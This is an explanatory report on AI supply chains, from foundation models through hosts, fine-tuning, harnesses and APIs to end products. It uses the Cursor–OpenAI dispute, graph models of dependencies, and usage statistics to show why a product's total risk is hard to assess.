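# AI supply chains, from foundation models to end products, and the problem of assessing their total risk

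## The layers between a trained model and a product

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations and components through which a trained AI model becomes a product. A few companies train the large models. Many more rent those models, alter them, build software around them and sell the result, so a person who types a question into a bank's website may be using the work of four or five firms and know the name of only one. "Upstream" means closer to the training of the model, and "downstream" means closer to the end user.

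Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) divide the chain into five layers (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025). *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) describes them from the bottom up. The first is computing power, or "compute", which means the specialised chips and fast memory used to train and run models. The second is infrastructure, the data centres and cloud services on which firms build, store and operate models. The third is training data and the tools for working with them. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) includes in this layer the firms that label data and those that supply human feedback on a model's answers for use in training. These three layers feed the fourth, foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which other people can adapt to many tasks. The fifth is applications, such as ChatGPT or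 GitHub Copilot.

Some layers have far more companies than others. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips at over 90%, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing at nearly three-quarters. They cite a count of more than 300 foundation models, though only a few firms make them. Rishabh and Shreeti looked for every AI producer worth more than $500 million and found 1,246, nearly 700 of them in the United States and around 250 in China.

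Each layer is a role, and one company can fill several. Frost and colleagues found that, on average, the large listed American AI firms worked in two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four, and that some work in all five. Other firms are hard to assign to a layer. Rishabh and Shreeti placed Indian IT companies such as Wipro under infrastructure but acknowledged that their business is closer to consulting and connecting other companies' systems.

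That awkward case points to a gap in the BIS scheme. An assessment of what a product might do to its users starts with the finished model, after the chips and data have been used for training. The scheme goes from that model to applications in a single step. Most differences between products arise within that step, which is also where the supply chain begins to branch.

### Hosting: from a file to a service

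A finished model is physically a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that these files are both information that people can inspect and copy and, with the right computers, a tool that people can use without seeing that information.

The host is the organisation that supplies those computers and runs the model on them for others. It usually offers the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which other firms' software sends requests and receives answers. The developer, the company that trained the model, may host it, leave hosting to a cloud company, or do both. OpenAI's models, for instance, are available from OpenAI and through two cloud services, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. A host may also decide when to retire a model. Amazon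 Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Anthropic's Claude models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a compilation of the companies' notices by a technical how-to site. A product maker, the organisation that builds a product on someone else's model, therefore has to know which host it buys from as well as which model it uses.

### What adaptation changes

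The cheapest way to adapt a model is to change its input text. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the product maker's software places before whatever the user types. Shevlane gives an early example, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that was meant to discuss only mathematics. The software inserted each user's question into a template containing two mathematical questions with correct answers, followed by a question about the 1996 presidential election with a polite refusal. GPT-3 then continued the text. Shevlane describes the hope that the model would generalise from these examples and refuse other off-topic questions too. This method left the model's weights unchanged and did not guarantee that it would refuse.

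Retrieval also changes the model's input. The software searches a store of documents, picks out passages that seem relevant and adds them to the user's question. The model can then use information that did not exist when its developer trained it, such as this morning's price list. The quality of the answer depends partly on the document store, which the product maker can change at any time.

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by altering its weights through further training, usually on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A product maker can do this by sending examples to the developer's servers, or on its own machines if it has a copy of the model. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report.

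Other adaptations change the software around the model rather than its weights or instructions. A filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks certain kinds of content. Tools let the model take actions, such as searching the web or changing a database entry. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a request in an agreed format, which the surrounding software carries out if the product maker has given permission.

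That surrounding software is called the harness. It supplies the instructions and tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and has the model try again when something fails. A coding harness typically shows the model the relevant files, runs the program it writes and returns any error messages. The analyst firm IDC (2026) calls Cursor a "leading coding harness", which is a fair description, since Cursor lets users choose among models from several developers. A configuration is a particular combination of model, fine-tuning, harness, tools and permissions, so two products built on the same model can have very different configurations.

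### Forms of access and what the developer keeps

What outsiders can do with a model depends on what the developer gives them. Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a model without giving them enough information to reproduce or modify it. These arrangements rely on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data (a software control) or vet customers and reject those who plan to offer diagnosis (a procedural control). Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining or copying the model.

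Shevlane's case for access through the cloud rests on the second set. Safety work on a model is much less useful if recipients can undo it by retraining the model, which they can't do without a copy. Releasing only part of the information does not solve the problem. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users could not run it, while others found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete chatbot. Shevlane also considered protecting copies that run on users' own machines, such as by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, but judged that this would be difficult.

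Shevlane raises the objection that the scheme concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that users who freely download a model can do as they like with it but have no say over how everyone else uses it.

A model can be locked, free to download, or somewhere in between. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes seven levels of access.

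| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Decide everything |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Keep the model, but not take back the knowledge |
| 2. Query API | The model's outputs | Filter, limit the number of requests, withdraw access |
| 3. Modular API | Outputs, plus a view of some components or of the training | Log use, prevent fine-tuning, withdraw access |
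| 4. Gated download | A copy, after application or registration | Check identities, set terms, refuse applicants |
| 5. Ungated download | A copy for anyone, perhaps with parts missing | Count downloads |
| 6. Fully open | Every component | Nothing that would undo the release |

A chat window and an ordinary API both belong at level 2, but the API gives outsiders much more control. The developer writes the system prompt and runs the harness for its own chat window, while a product maker using the API does both itself.

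The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Brammer's third level assumes that the developer prevents fine-tuning, but OpenAI has since sold fine-tuning through its API, much as Shevlane had expected, so customers can modify the model without ever having a copy of it. Brammer also describes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, as structured access. Shevlane had expressly ruled this out, because OpenAI gave away each version without any control on modification and the smaller ones were worse at everything. Shevlane's stricter usage is more helpful because it distinguishes handing a model over late from not handing it over at all.

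Models released only to approved users often leak. When Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, it promised to judge applications from researchers case by case. Brammer records that the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights from the moment of release.

A developer that supplies its model through an API keeps much more control over it, as a dispute in 2026 showed. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with 12 November as the proposed date, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after a change of control, according to Shah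 and Kalia's report for Reuters. Even then, Cursor's users could still have reached the models with their own API key or through Azure or Bedrock, as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explained. OpenAI reversed its decision, and by December the two companies had a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses Cursor's new name.

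Developers also use this hold routinely when they retire old models. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3 in its API. Versions that customers have fine-tuned from them stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Google instead redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026, so a product keeps running but may behave differently even though its maker has not changed its code.

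### One request through a customer-service chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop, the product maker, runs a customer-service chatbot on its website. It rents a model through an API from a cloud company, the host. Another company, the developer, trained the model, and a fourth sells the shop a filter. A customer writes that her new table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund. In the list below, "responsible" means in practical control of the step, regardless of legal duties.

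1. The customer types her message and presses send. She is responsible for her own words.
2. The shop's software assembles a longer text around the message. It contains a system prompt (be polite, discuss only orders, refund up to €200), her order record from the shop's database, and the paragraph on damaged goods that retrieval has found in the returns policy. The shop is responsible for all of these additions.
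3. The software sends the whole text to the host, which checks the shop's API key, runs the model and returns the output. The host is responsible for the machines and for the data while they are on them. The developer is responsible for the behaviour that training put into the weights, and nobody there need touch the request.
4. The output is a request to use the refund tool, for €180. The shop's harness compares the sum with the limit, makes the payment and sends a confirmation back to the host for a second run of the model, which produces a draft reply. The shop is responsible, because it connected the tool and set the limit.
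5. The shop's software passes the draft to the filter company, whose classifier looks for abusive language and for other customers' personal details, and returns a verdict. The filter company is responsible for the verdict, the shop for what happens when the verdict is "block".
6. The shop's website displays the reply, and the customer reads that her refund is on its way.

One message from the customer has led to two runs of the model and one payment. Because the filter reads only the draft reply, it runs too late to stop the payment. If the shop had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, the shop would also be the host, and the developer could neither cut off the service nor replace the model.

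## The trunk, branch and leaf picture, and where it fails

People often picture an AI supply chain as a tree. The foundation model is the trunk. The branches are the ways companies offer the model, such as through a cloud company's API or as a fine-tuned copy, and the leaves are the end products. For the furniture shop, the rented model is the trunk, the cloud company's API is a branch, and the chatbot is one of many leaves.

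In mathematics, a rooted tree has a single starting point. Every other point hangs from exactly one point above it, and no path leads back to where it began. Applied to AI products, the picture makes three claims:

- **Inheritance:** a leaf has the properties of its trunk, including its faults.
- **Widening:** each level has many more members than the one above.
- **Reach:** a change to the trunk gets to every leaf.

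If all three held, an assessor could learn most of what matters by testing the trunk, and a developer could fix thousands of products by fixing one model.

Whether and when a change to a foundation model reaches a product depends on how the product gets its model. When Google redirects requests from an old model to a newer one, the change reaches every product still set to use the old one. OpenAI sells dated snapshots, which are frozen versions of a model, so a product maker that chooses a particular snapshot keeps it until OpenAI shuts it down. Requests for that snapshot then return an error, as TecAdmin explains. The developer can't shut down an open-weight model on the product maker's own server, but the developer's later repairs reach it only if the product maker installs them.

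The supply chain widens overall, since products far outnumber foundation models, but it does so less consistently in the middle. Microsoft lists models from 11 outside developers on its Azure cloud service, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, and also sells OpenAI's models. An outage or security flaw at Azure could therefore affect products built on models from a dozen developers. The tree picture obscures this shared risk because it shows Azure as a separate branch on each of a dozen trees.

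### From streams to graphs

The terms "upstream" and "downstream" put two parties in order without implying that properties pass down or that numbers grow along the chain. Some writers add "midstream", a term from the oil industry, for the hosts and fine-tuners in between. The terms work best for describing relations between two parties and are unreliable as labels for kinds of company, because a firm can be downstream of one model and upstream of another.

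*Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues at Stanford, is a public catalogue of AI systems that replaces the tree with a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Each node is an asset, meaning a dataset, a model or an application. Each edge is a dependency, such as that of Microsoft's Bing search engine on GPT-4. In March 2023 the catalogue held 262 assets and 356 dependencies. A tree with 262 nodes has exactly 261 edges, so at least 95 of the dependencies would not fit into one. Datasets, which the trunk picture leaves out, probably account for some of these, since a model usually draws on several datasets.

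*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) defines a supply chain as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of components and E the set of links between them. A link shows that one component, the "parent", was used to make another. Everything further back along the links is an "ancestor". Each component also has a function that describes how its parents combine to produce it. A component may have any number of parents, and links may form a loop. One example in the paper is a tool that transcribes doctors' appointments, made from one company's language model and patient data from two hospitals. A tree could show only one of the tool's three parents.

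Hopkins and colleagues use the graph to define several problems precisely. One is that AI components blend, like ingredients in a soup. Different components could have produced a fine-tuned model that behaves the same way, so an investigator who has only the finished model can't reliably work out what went into it.

Interactions between components can also be hidden, because a maker usually knows its component's parents, and perhaps their parents, but not the whole graph. The furniture shop knows that it uses a rented model and a filter, but it may not know that the filter company trained its classifier on examples labelled by the same model. A classifier trained that way may miss the mistakes that the model tends to make.

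Hopkins and colleagues also define "dispersed control", which exists when a company cannot undo an upstream change by adjusting its own component. The shop would face this if a new version of the model handled refund requests differently and rewording the system prompt could not restore the old behaviour.

Their analysis covers only models and datasets. It leaves out hosts, harnesses, tools and permissions, which account for many of the differences between products built on the same model.

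### How explanations degrade along a chain

The first of the paper's two case studies concerns information that companies pass down the chain. Suppose an employer must explain why its hiring software rejected an applicant. The software relies on outside services, such as one that reads scanned documents and another that extracts the relevant text. The software's maker can examine its own model but not its suppliers' models, so it has to base its explanation partly on the explanations they provide.

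Hopkins and colleagues study explanations that are "locally linear". A company makes many small changes to its model's inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a straight-line rule to the results. For example, the rule might be that one more year of experience raises an applicant's score by a certain amount. Each company estimates a rule for its own model and passes it to the next company, which combines it with its own using the chain rule of calculus. Every estimate contains some error because it comes from a limited number of trials.

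For a straight chain of d companies, they prove that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

C^(d−1) × (error of the first company's explanation) + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2)).

C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the models react to their inputs and how noisy the estimates are. If C were 2 and the chain had five companies, the first company's error could count 16 times over. The bound grows exponentially only when C is above 1. The paper shows that the bound is tight, so errors this large are possible in theory, but a given chain's errors may be much smaller.

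They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data with 12 features. The networks formed trees that ran the opposite way from the trunk picture, with one product at the bottom and several suppliers above it, each with suppliers of its own. In each of 50 trials, they compared the explanation pieced together from the suppliers with one computed with access to the whole system, for 100 inputs. The two pointed in increasingly different directions with longer chains and more suppliers per company.

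In the simulations, rejected applicants who followed the pieced-together explanation also consistently had to change more than necessary before the software accepted them. Someone might spend a year gaining a qualification when a different change would have improved their result sooner.

This is good evidence about one kind of explanation. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that it should make people careful about passing any information along a chain, which is reasonable, but their theorem does not cover a written safety report or a list of known faults. A product maker could in principle avoid the loss by querying its suppliers' models directly, hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation. Hopkins and colleagues set this option aside because it could raise API costs by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that if a law requires explanations, policymakers must either keep chains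 short or demand more accurate explanations from every supplier as chains grow.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

The second case study tests the inheritance claim directly. A developer trains a model to be fair in some defined sense, and a product maker fine-tunes it. Hopkins and colleagues ask whether the model stays fair and what trade-offs its fairness involves.

They used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs that a model must sort into water birds and land birds. The background, land or water, stood in for a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Water birds appear mostly over water, so a model can do fairly well by looking at the background and ignoring the bird, which a fair model should not do.

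The base models were standard image classifiers (ResNet18), trained with a penalty for unfairness. Fairness was defined in one of three ways, as equal rates across both backgrounds of positive answers, of false positives, or of both true and false positives. The penalty ranged in strength from 0 to 25.6, and the base training was repeated with 20 random starting points. The resulting models were then fine-tuned on separate photographs with a fairness penalty of their own. The experiment produced more than 10,000 models in total.

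A stronger penalty on the base model left the fine-tuned models with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The base model's penalty affected that trade-off more than the fine-tuning penalty did. Using the same definition of fairness at both stages did not consistently help.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain the result. In a simplified model of fine-tuning,

A × (ε_v / ε_p) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ B × η_v.

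Here ε_p and ε_v measure how much the base model and the fine-tuned model still depend on the attribute that the developer wanted to neutralise. η_v measures how much the fine-tuned model depends on the attribute that the product maker wants to neutralise, which may be a different one. ‖r‖ is the size of the weights learned in fine-tuning, and A and B depend on the models and the kinds of fairness involved. The product maker can undo the developer's work by letting ε_v grow, but this raises the minimum ‖r‖. Its own fairness goal requires a small η_v, which lowers the maximum ‖r‖, so it has to trade off undoing the developer's work against meeting its own goal.

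A fine-tuned model can lose a property that the developer trained into the base model, while the developer's choice to train for that property still makes the product less accurate or less fair in another way. An assessor therefore can't assume that a good test result for the trunk carries over to the leaf, or that the product maker caused a weakness found in the leaf.

The size of the effect in a commercial language model is unclear. The experiment used small image classifiers, and fine-tuning changed only their final layer. A product maker that retrains all of a model's weights is less constrained by the developer's choices.

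### Five cases that do not fit the tree

A single product can use models from several developers. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers its clients one interface to models from OpenAI, Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A product built on this interface can have several trunks, or reach the same trunk by two branches. If one trunk fails, the product may keep working with another. Each developer can test only its own model, not how the product combines the models.

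**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends many prompts to a strong model and uses the answers as training examples, so it doesn't need a copy of the strong model's weights. According to Benzinga (2026), Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. Awesome Agents' *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models* reports that he described the extent as "partly".

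The tree shows Grok as a separate trunk. A graph would show a path from OpenAI's models, through a set of their outputs, to Grok. Grok could pick up habits and errors this way, but because xAI already has the training examples, OpenAI could later repair or retire the original model without changing Grok. Companies can easily keep such links quiet, and this one became public through a lawsuit.

Anyone who has two open-weight models of the same design can merge them, for example by averaging their weights. Hopkins and colleagues include merging among the ordinary operations in AI supply chains. The two models are often fine-tuned versions of the same original, so merging them rejoins branches that had divided. The merged model has two parents, and neither parent's test results show which of their properties it has kept.

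Companies use a language model to write articles, blogs and CVs, and its developer later collects those texts to train the next version, so the leaves feed the trunk. Hopkins and colleagues warn that such a loop can make writing more uniform, though fresh data from elsewhere may weaken the effect. A graph can show the loop itself, or it can treat each version of the model as a separate node, so that version one leads to the articles and the articles lead to version two. Separate nodes are more useful to an investigator because they show which version influenced which.

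An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and decides for itself what to do next. Its maker cannot draw its exact supply chain in advance, because the agent chooses its tools as it works. A coding agent that receives a bug report might search the web, install a stranger's software package or hand part of the work to another model. The maker can tell from the agent's permissions what it could use, but needs a log of the run to find out what it used.

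### Cursor, before and after the cut-off date

Cursor combines several of these cases. In August 2026 its users could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Grok models developed with SpaceX's AI unit. The technology site tbreak describes the Grok models as "first-party options". Cursor's own Composer 2 was built from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

Cursor had also moved upstream. In June, SpaceX said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that its AI unit had spent months "jointly training a model with Cursor". Cursor was therefore a product maker, a fine-tuner of someone else's model and a co-developer of a new one. There may also have been a second path from OpenAI to Cursor, through Grok, if the Grok models on offer still carried anything from xAI's earlier distillation.

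In August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor. Cursor could keep the existing models until 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, but would receive no new ones, including Astra, the stronger model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI distrusted SpaceX because Musk's companies had breached contracts before. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) also saw a commercial side, since OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure".

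In the tree picture, a leaf dies when it loses its trunk. Without OpenAI's models, Cursor would have lost only part of its service, because it would still have had other developers' models. Users could also have reached OpenAI's models with their own API keys, though this would have been an imperfect substitute. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that several of Cursor's most convenient features worked only when requests went through Cursor's own connection, so the product would have differed depending on how users reached the same OpenAI model.

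OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and the new agreement followed on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, by then called Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Clubic noted that the companies had given almost no details of the stronger protections, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new terms would prevent distillation.

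Moonshot AI cannot recall the weights that Cursor has already downloaded, but political pressure could still lead Cursor to stop using them. Cursor has told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, UA.News reports.

A diagram of Cursor's supply chain drawn in August would have needed corrections to the owner, the name and the list of models by December. The new name can also confuse record-keepers, because SpaceX's June statement mentioned Cursor and Grok Build as two separate products.

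### When a tree is enough

The tree works well for questions about one model at one moment. If a developer discovers a dangerous fault in a model that it supplies only through live services, the tree shows whom to warn. Every product built on that model may have the fault, so its maker should check. The tree also helps newcomers understand why one developer's decision can matter to thousands of businesses that have never dealt with that developer.

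An investigator who starts from a harmful product has to trace its supply chain upstream. The product has several suppliers, some of which may share an ancestor, and a model may have learned from a competitor's outputs. The investigator therefore needs a graph, and a more detailed one than Stanford's researchers or Hopkins and colleagues have proposed. It would need to include hosts, harnesses and tools, date every link, and record whether each link is a live service, a downloaded copy or a set of training data, because a developer can correct or withdraw a live service but not the other two.

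## How APIs and products multiply the uses of one model

Most nodes in such a graph would lie downstream of the model, because a developer can train a model once and sell it any number of times. Several mechanisms turn one model into thousands of products, and they reinforce one another.

### Where the copies and variants come from

An API lets a company build a product on a model without paying to train one. Suppose that training a capable model costs €50 million (an invented figure) and that the furniture shop's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month. If the shop had to train its own model, each conversation in the first year would cost more than €400. Through an API, the shop pays only for the text it sends and receives, perhaps a few cents per conversation, and can stop whenever it likes. The developer spreads the €50 million over all its customers. Product makers can therefore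 try many ideas too small to justify training a model, even if they end up dropping most of them.

Cloud marketplaces then resell the same model. A bank that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud can switch on a model in Bedrock under its existing contract, so the developer reaches a customer that might never have signed up with it directly. Routing services also resell models. They give product makers one API and one account for many models, and forward each request to a host that is cheap, fast or available at that moment. Although the underlying model is the same, the product may vary with the route because hosts can set different filters, usage limits and retirement dates.

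Established software already has customers, whereas a new chatbot has to attract them. When the maker of an email or accounting program adds a button that drafts replies, every customer may have the feature after the next update. None of them chose the model behind it, and some may not notice that the feature uses one. The maker can later replace the model without asking them.

Companies can also offer their software inside a chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced apps that other companies build and that run in ChatGPT's chat window. TechInformed reported that Spotify and Zillow were among the partners in OpenAI's demonstrations. A company with such an app can reach ChatGPT's users without renting a model itself.

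Customers often configure a finished product further. If the furniture shop had bought its chatbot ready-made, the seller might supply the same program to hundreds of other shops. Each would write its own instructions, upload its own returns policy and decide what the chatbot may do. One might allow refunds of up to €200 and another up to €2,000, while a third might forbid payments but let the chatbot rebook deliveries.

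Anyone can alter an open-weight model and publish the result, so new versions can multiply without anyone selling them. Common changes include fine-tuning, merging, quantization and adding adapters. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, which makes the files smaller and lets the model run on cheaper machines. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed, that users can attach to the model or remove. No central register records these versions, so the original developer may never hear of them.

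### An invented example: 400,000 configurations

Suppose that a developer sells one model by four routes: its own API, two cloud marketplaces and a routing service. Each route supplies 5,000 products, no product uses more than one route, and customers configure each product in 20 different ways. All these numbers are invented. They give

4 routes × 5,000 products × 20 configurations = 400,000 configurations of one model.

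The total is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the four routes all supplied the same 5,000 products, and each customer used only one route, there would be 100,000 configurations. With 2 configurations per product instead of 20, the original total would fall to 40,000, and with 200 it would rise to 4 million. Outsiders can look up the sales routes, but they are unlikely to learn how many ways customers have set up a product. Although the example uses an average of 20, a real market would probably be uneven, with thousands of customers for a few products and a handful for most. The example also assumes that the developer does not release the weights. For an open-weight model, the calculation would have to include private copies, which nobody could count.

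Even if the figures were exact, 400,000 would not be the number of distinct uses. Thousands of the configurations might answer the same questions about late parcels, with a different shop's name in each system prompt. A general assistant that an employer gives to its staff is one configuration, but one person may use it to translate a contract and another to check the dose of a medicine. The total also depends on how finely one divides uses. Refunding a table and refunding a flight could be one use or two, and many such decisions could change the total enormously.

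A count of the configurations built on a model would not measure their total risk. It would give a configuration that writes birthday greetings the same weight as one that makes payments, and one with ten million users the same weight as one with none. What each configuration can do depends partly on its tools, and the harm it could cause depends on how often and where people use it. The configurations are also not independent, because a single fault in the model could affect all of them.

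If no test result carried over from one configuration to another, an assessor would have to test every configuration in the total separately. At one working day per configuration, a team of 100 people would need about 18 years, and many of the products would have changed long before the team finished.

### What OpenAI reports about its API

Published figures on AI use don't count configurations. The closest to a count of products is a vendor's count of the people who build them. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that 4 million developers "have built with OpenAI" and that its API platform processed 6 billion tokens a minute. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. According to a transcript on the site Coconote, the opening speech also gave figures for 2023 of 2 million developers a week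 and about 300 million tokens a minute.

By these figures, API traffic grew twentyfold in about two years. The number of developers may not have doubled, because OpenAI's 2023 figure covers people who were active in a given week, while the newer one seems to cover everyone who has ever built something. The 4 million would then include a student who tried the API for one afternoon, and might include all 50 engineers at a company with a single product.

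Token counts measure how much text the models process, which is a poor guide to the number of products. A coding agent that rereads long files before every step can use more tokens in an hour than a small shop's chatbot uses in a month. Traffic could therefore grow twentyfold with only a modest increase in the number of products, if each used many more tokens. It is also unclear whether "the API platform" includes the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Azure. OpenAI announced both figures at an event meant to attract more developers, and by the end of 2026 they were more than a year old.

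### What Claude's API customers use it for

Anthropic publishes a more detailed account of how people use its Claude models, the Anthropic Economic Index, which also relies on a vendor's own figures. Anthropic samples conversations and uses an automated system to match each one to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in different occupations. The index's September 2025 edition was the first to examine how businesses use the API.

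Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic during a week in February, up from 28% in August 2025. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, the figure was only 19%. API traffic was more concentrated even though it can come from any number of outside products, which suggests that a large number of configurations may not mean an equally large number of distinct uses.

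Much of the API traffic is coding, and customer-service work such as billing questions is also common. Anthropic highlighted two kinds of automated work whose share had at least doubled in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. The other was trading, where the model monitors markets and proposes investments. A trading mistake could cost the user far more than a mistake in sales outreach, but a count of API requests doesn't measure that difference.

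Anthropic acknowledges that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. One job can thus appear as several kinds of activity, so the 33% probably understates how concentrated API use is. The sample also consists of pieces of traffic rather than customers, so a single company with a busy automated system could outweigh thousands of small ones.

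The newest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), limits its API data to traffic "routed directly through Anthropic", which excludes requests that Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud handle on their own services. In the invented example, a similar index would cover the developer's own API and perhaps the routing service, but not the two marketplaces.

The June edition also offers evidence that people use the same model differently in different products. Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. A classifier rated how much users left to Claude's judgement in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and by an average of 0.37 points across all conversations. When the output was a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth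 in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

Part of the difference could come from the models, since Anthropic's more capable Opus models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That is plausible, but people who choose a coding agent may already be more willing to delegate. The comparison also covers only Anthropic's own products, and other companies' products may differ more.

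### Descendants of open-weight models

Developers can't measure the use of open-weight models on other people's computers, so researchers count what people publish. Much of this is on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on the site and traces family trees through fine-tuned, quantized, adapted and merged versions. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of the site with about the same number of models and 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models.

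Neither number counts the derivatives of one model, or even derivatives alone. The 1.86 million entries include original models and many non-language models, such as image generators. Some entries may have no users. There are also far more links than models, so these "family trees" are not strictly trees. Merged models must account for some of the extra links, and some pairs of models may have more than one recorded relation.

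The links also depend on what publishers choose to document, and researchers often have to guess the rest. Hugging Face, for example, has no single label for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit", and excluded names containing "unquantized". This search would miss a quantized model with an uninformative name and no suitable tag.

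For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four people looked up information about individual models that was missing from the hosting site's data and the models' own descriptions. They had to search accompanying papers and code to find out whether a model derived from another, which is the first thing a central record of open-weight derivatives would list.

The same paper estimates that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through at least two rounds of derivation, such as a quantized copy of a fine-tuned model. An assessor who tested only originals and their direct descendants would miss these models. Their share of actual use is uncertain, because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test may download the same files every night.

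These counts come from researchers rather than from companies reporting their own success, but they cover only what is public. If a company downloads a model, fine-tunes it and runs the result on its own servers, the data may include only the download, and not the new model or the products built on it.

### How many businesses use AI

Surveys of businesses address the question from the other end of the supply chain. The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. The bureau divides the sample into six groups of about 200,000 and asks each group to respond every 12 weeks for a year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) says the results represent all US nonfarm businesses with employees.

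The Census Bureau has changed its main AI question twice in the past year or so (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The second change followed an executive order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In the table below, the earliest figure comes from the Federal Reserve (2026). The others come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

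| What the Bureau asked whether the business had used in the last two weeks | Period | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | Mid-2025 | About 9% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, in any business function | Two surveys from 5 October to 1 November 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

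Kent Applied's figures fit the range of 17% to 20% that the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives for December 2025 to May 2026. In the same months, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, the actual share was slightly above that range.

The first change of wording had a large effect. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 12% answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. Willison warns that these figures are not comparable, because the newer question also covers office work such as marketing and accounts. The growth since then is easier to trust. By early October 2026, the share of these large businesses answering yes had reached 40.7%, averaged over six surveys, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees.

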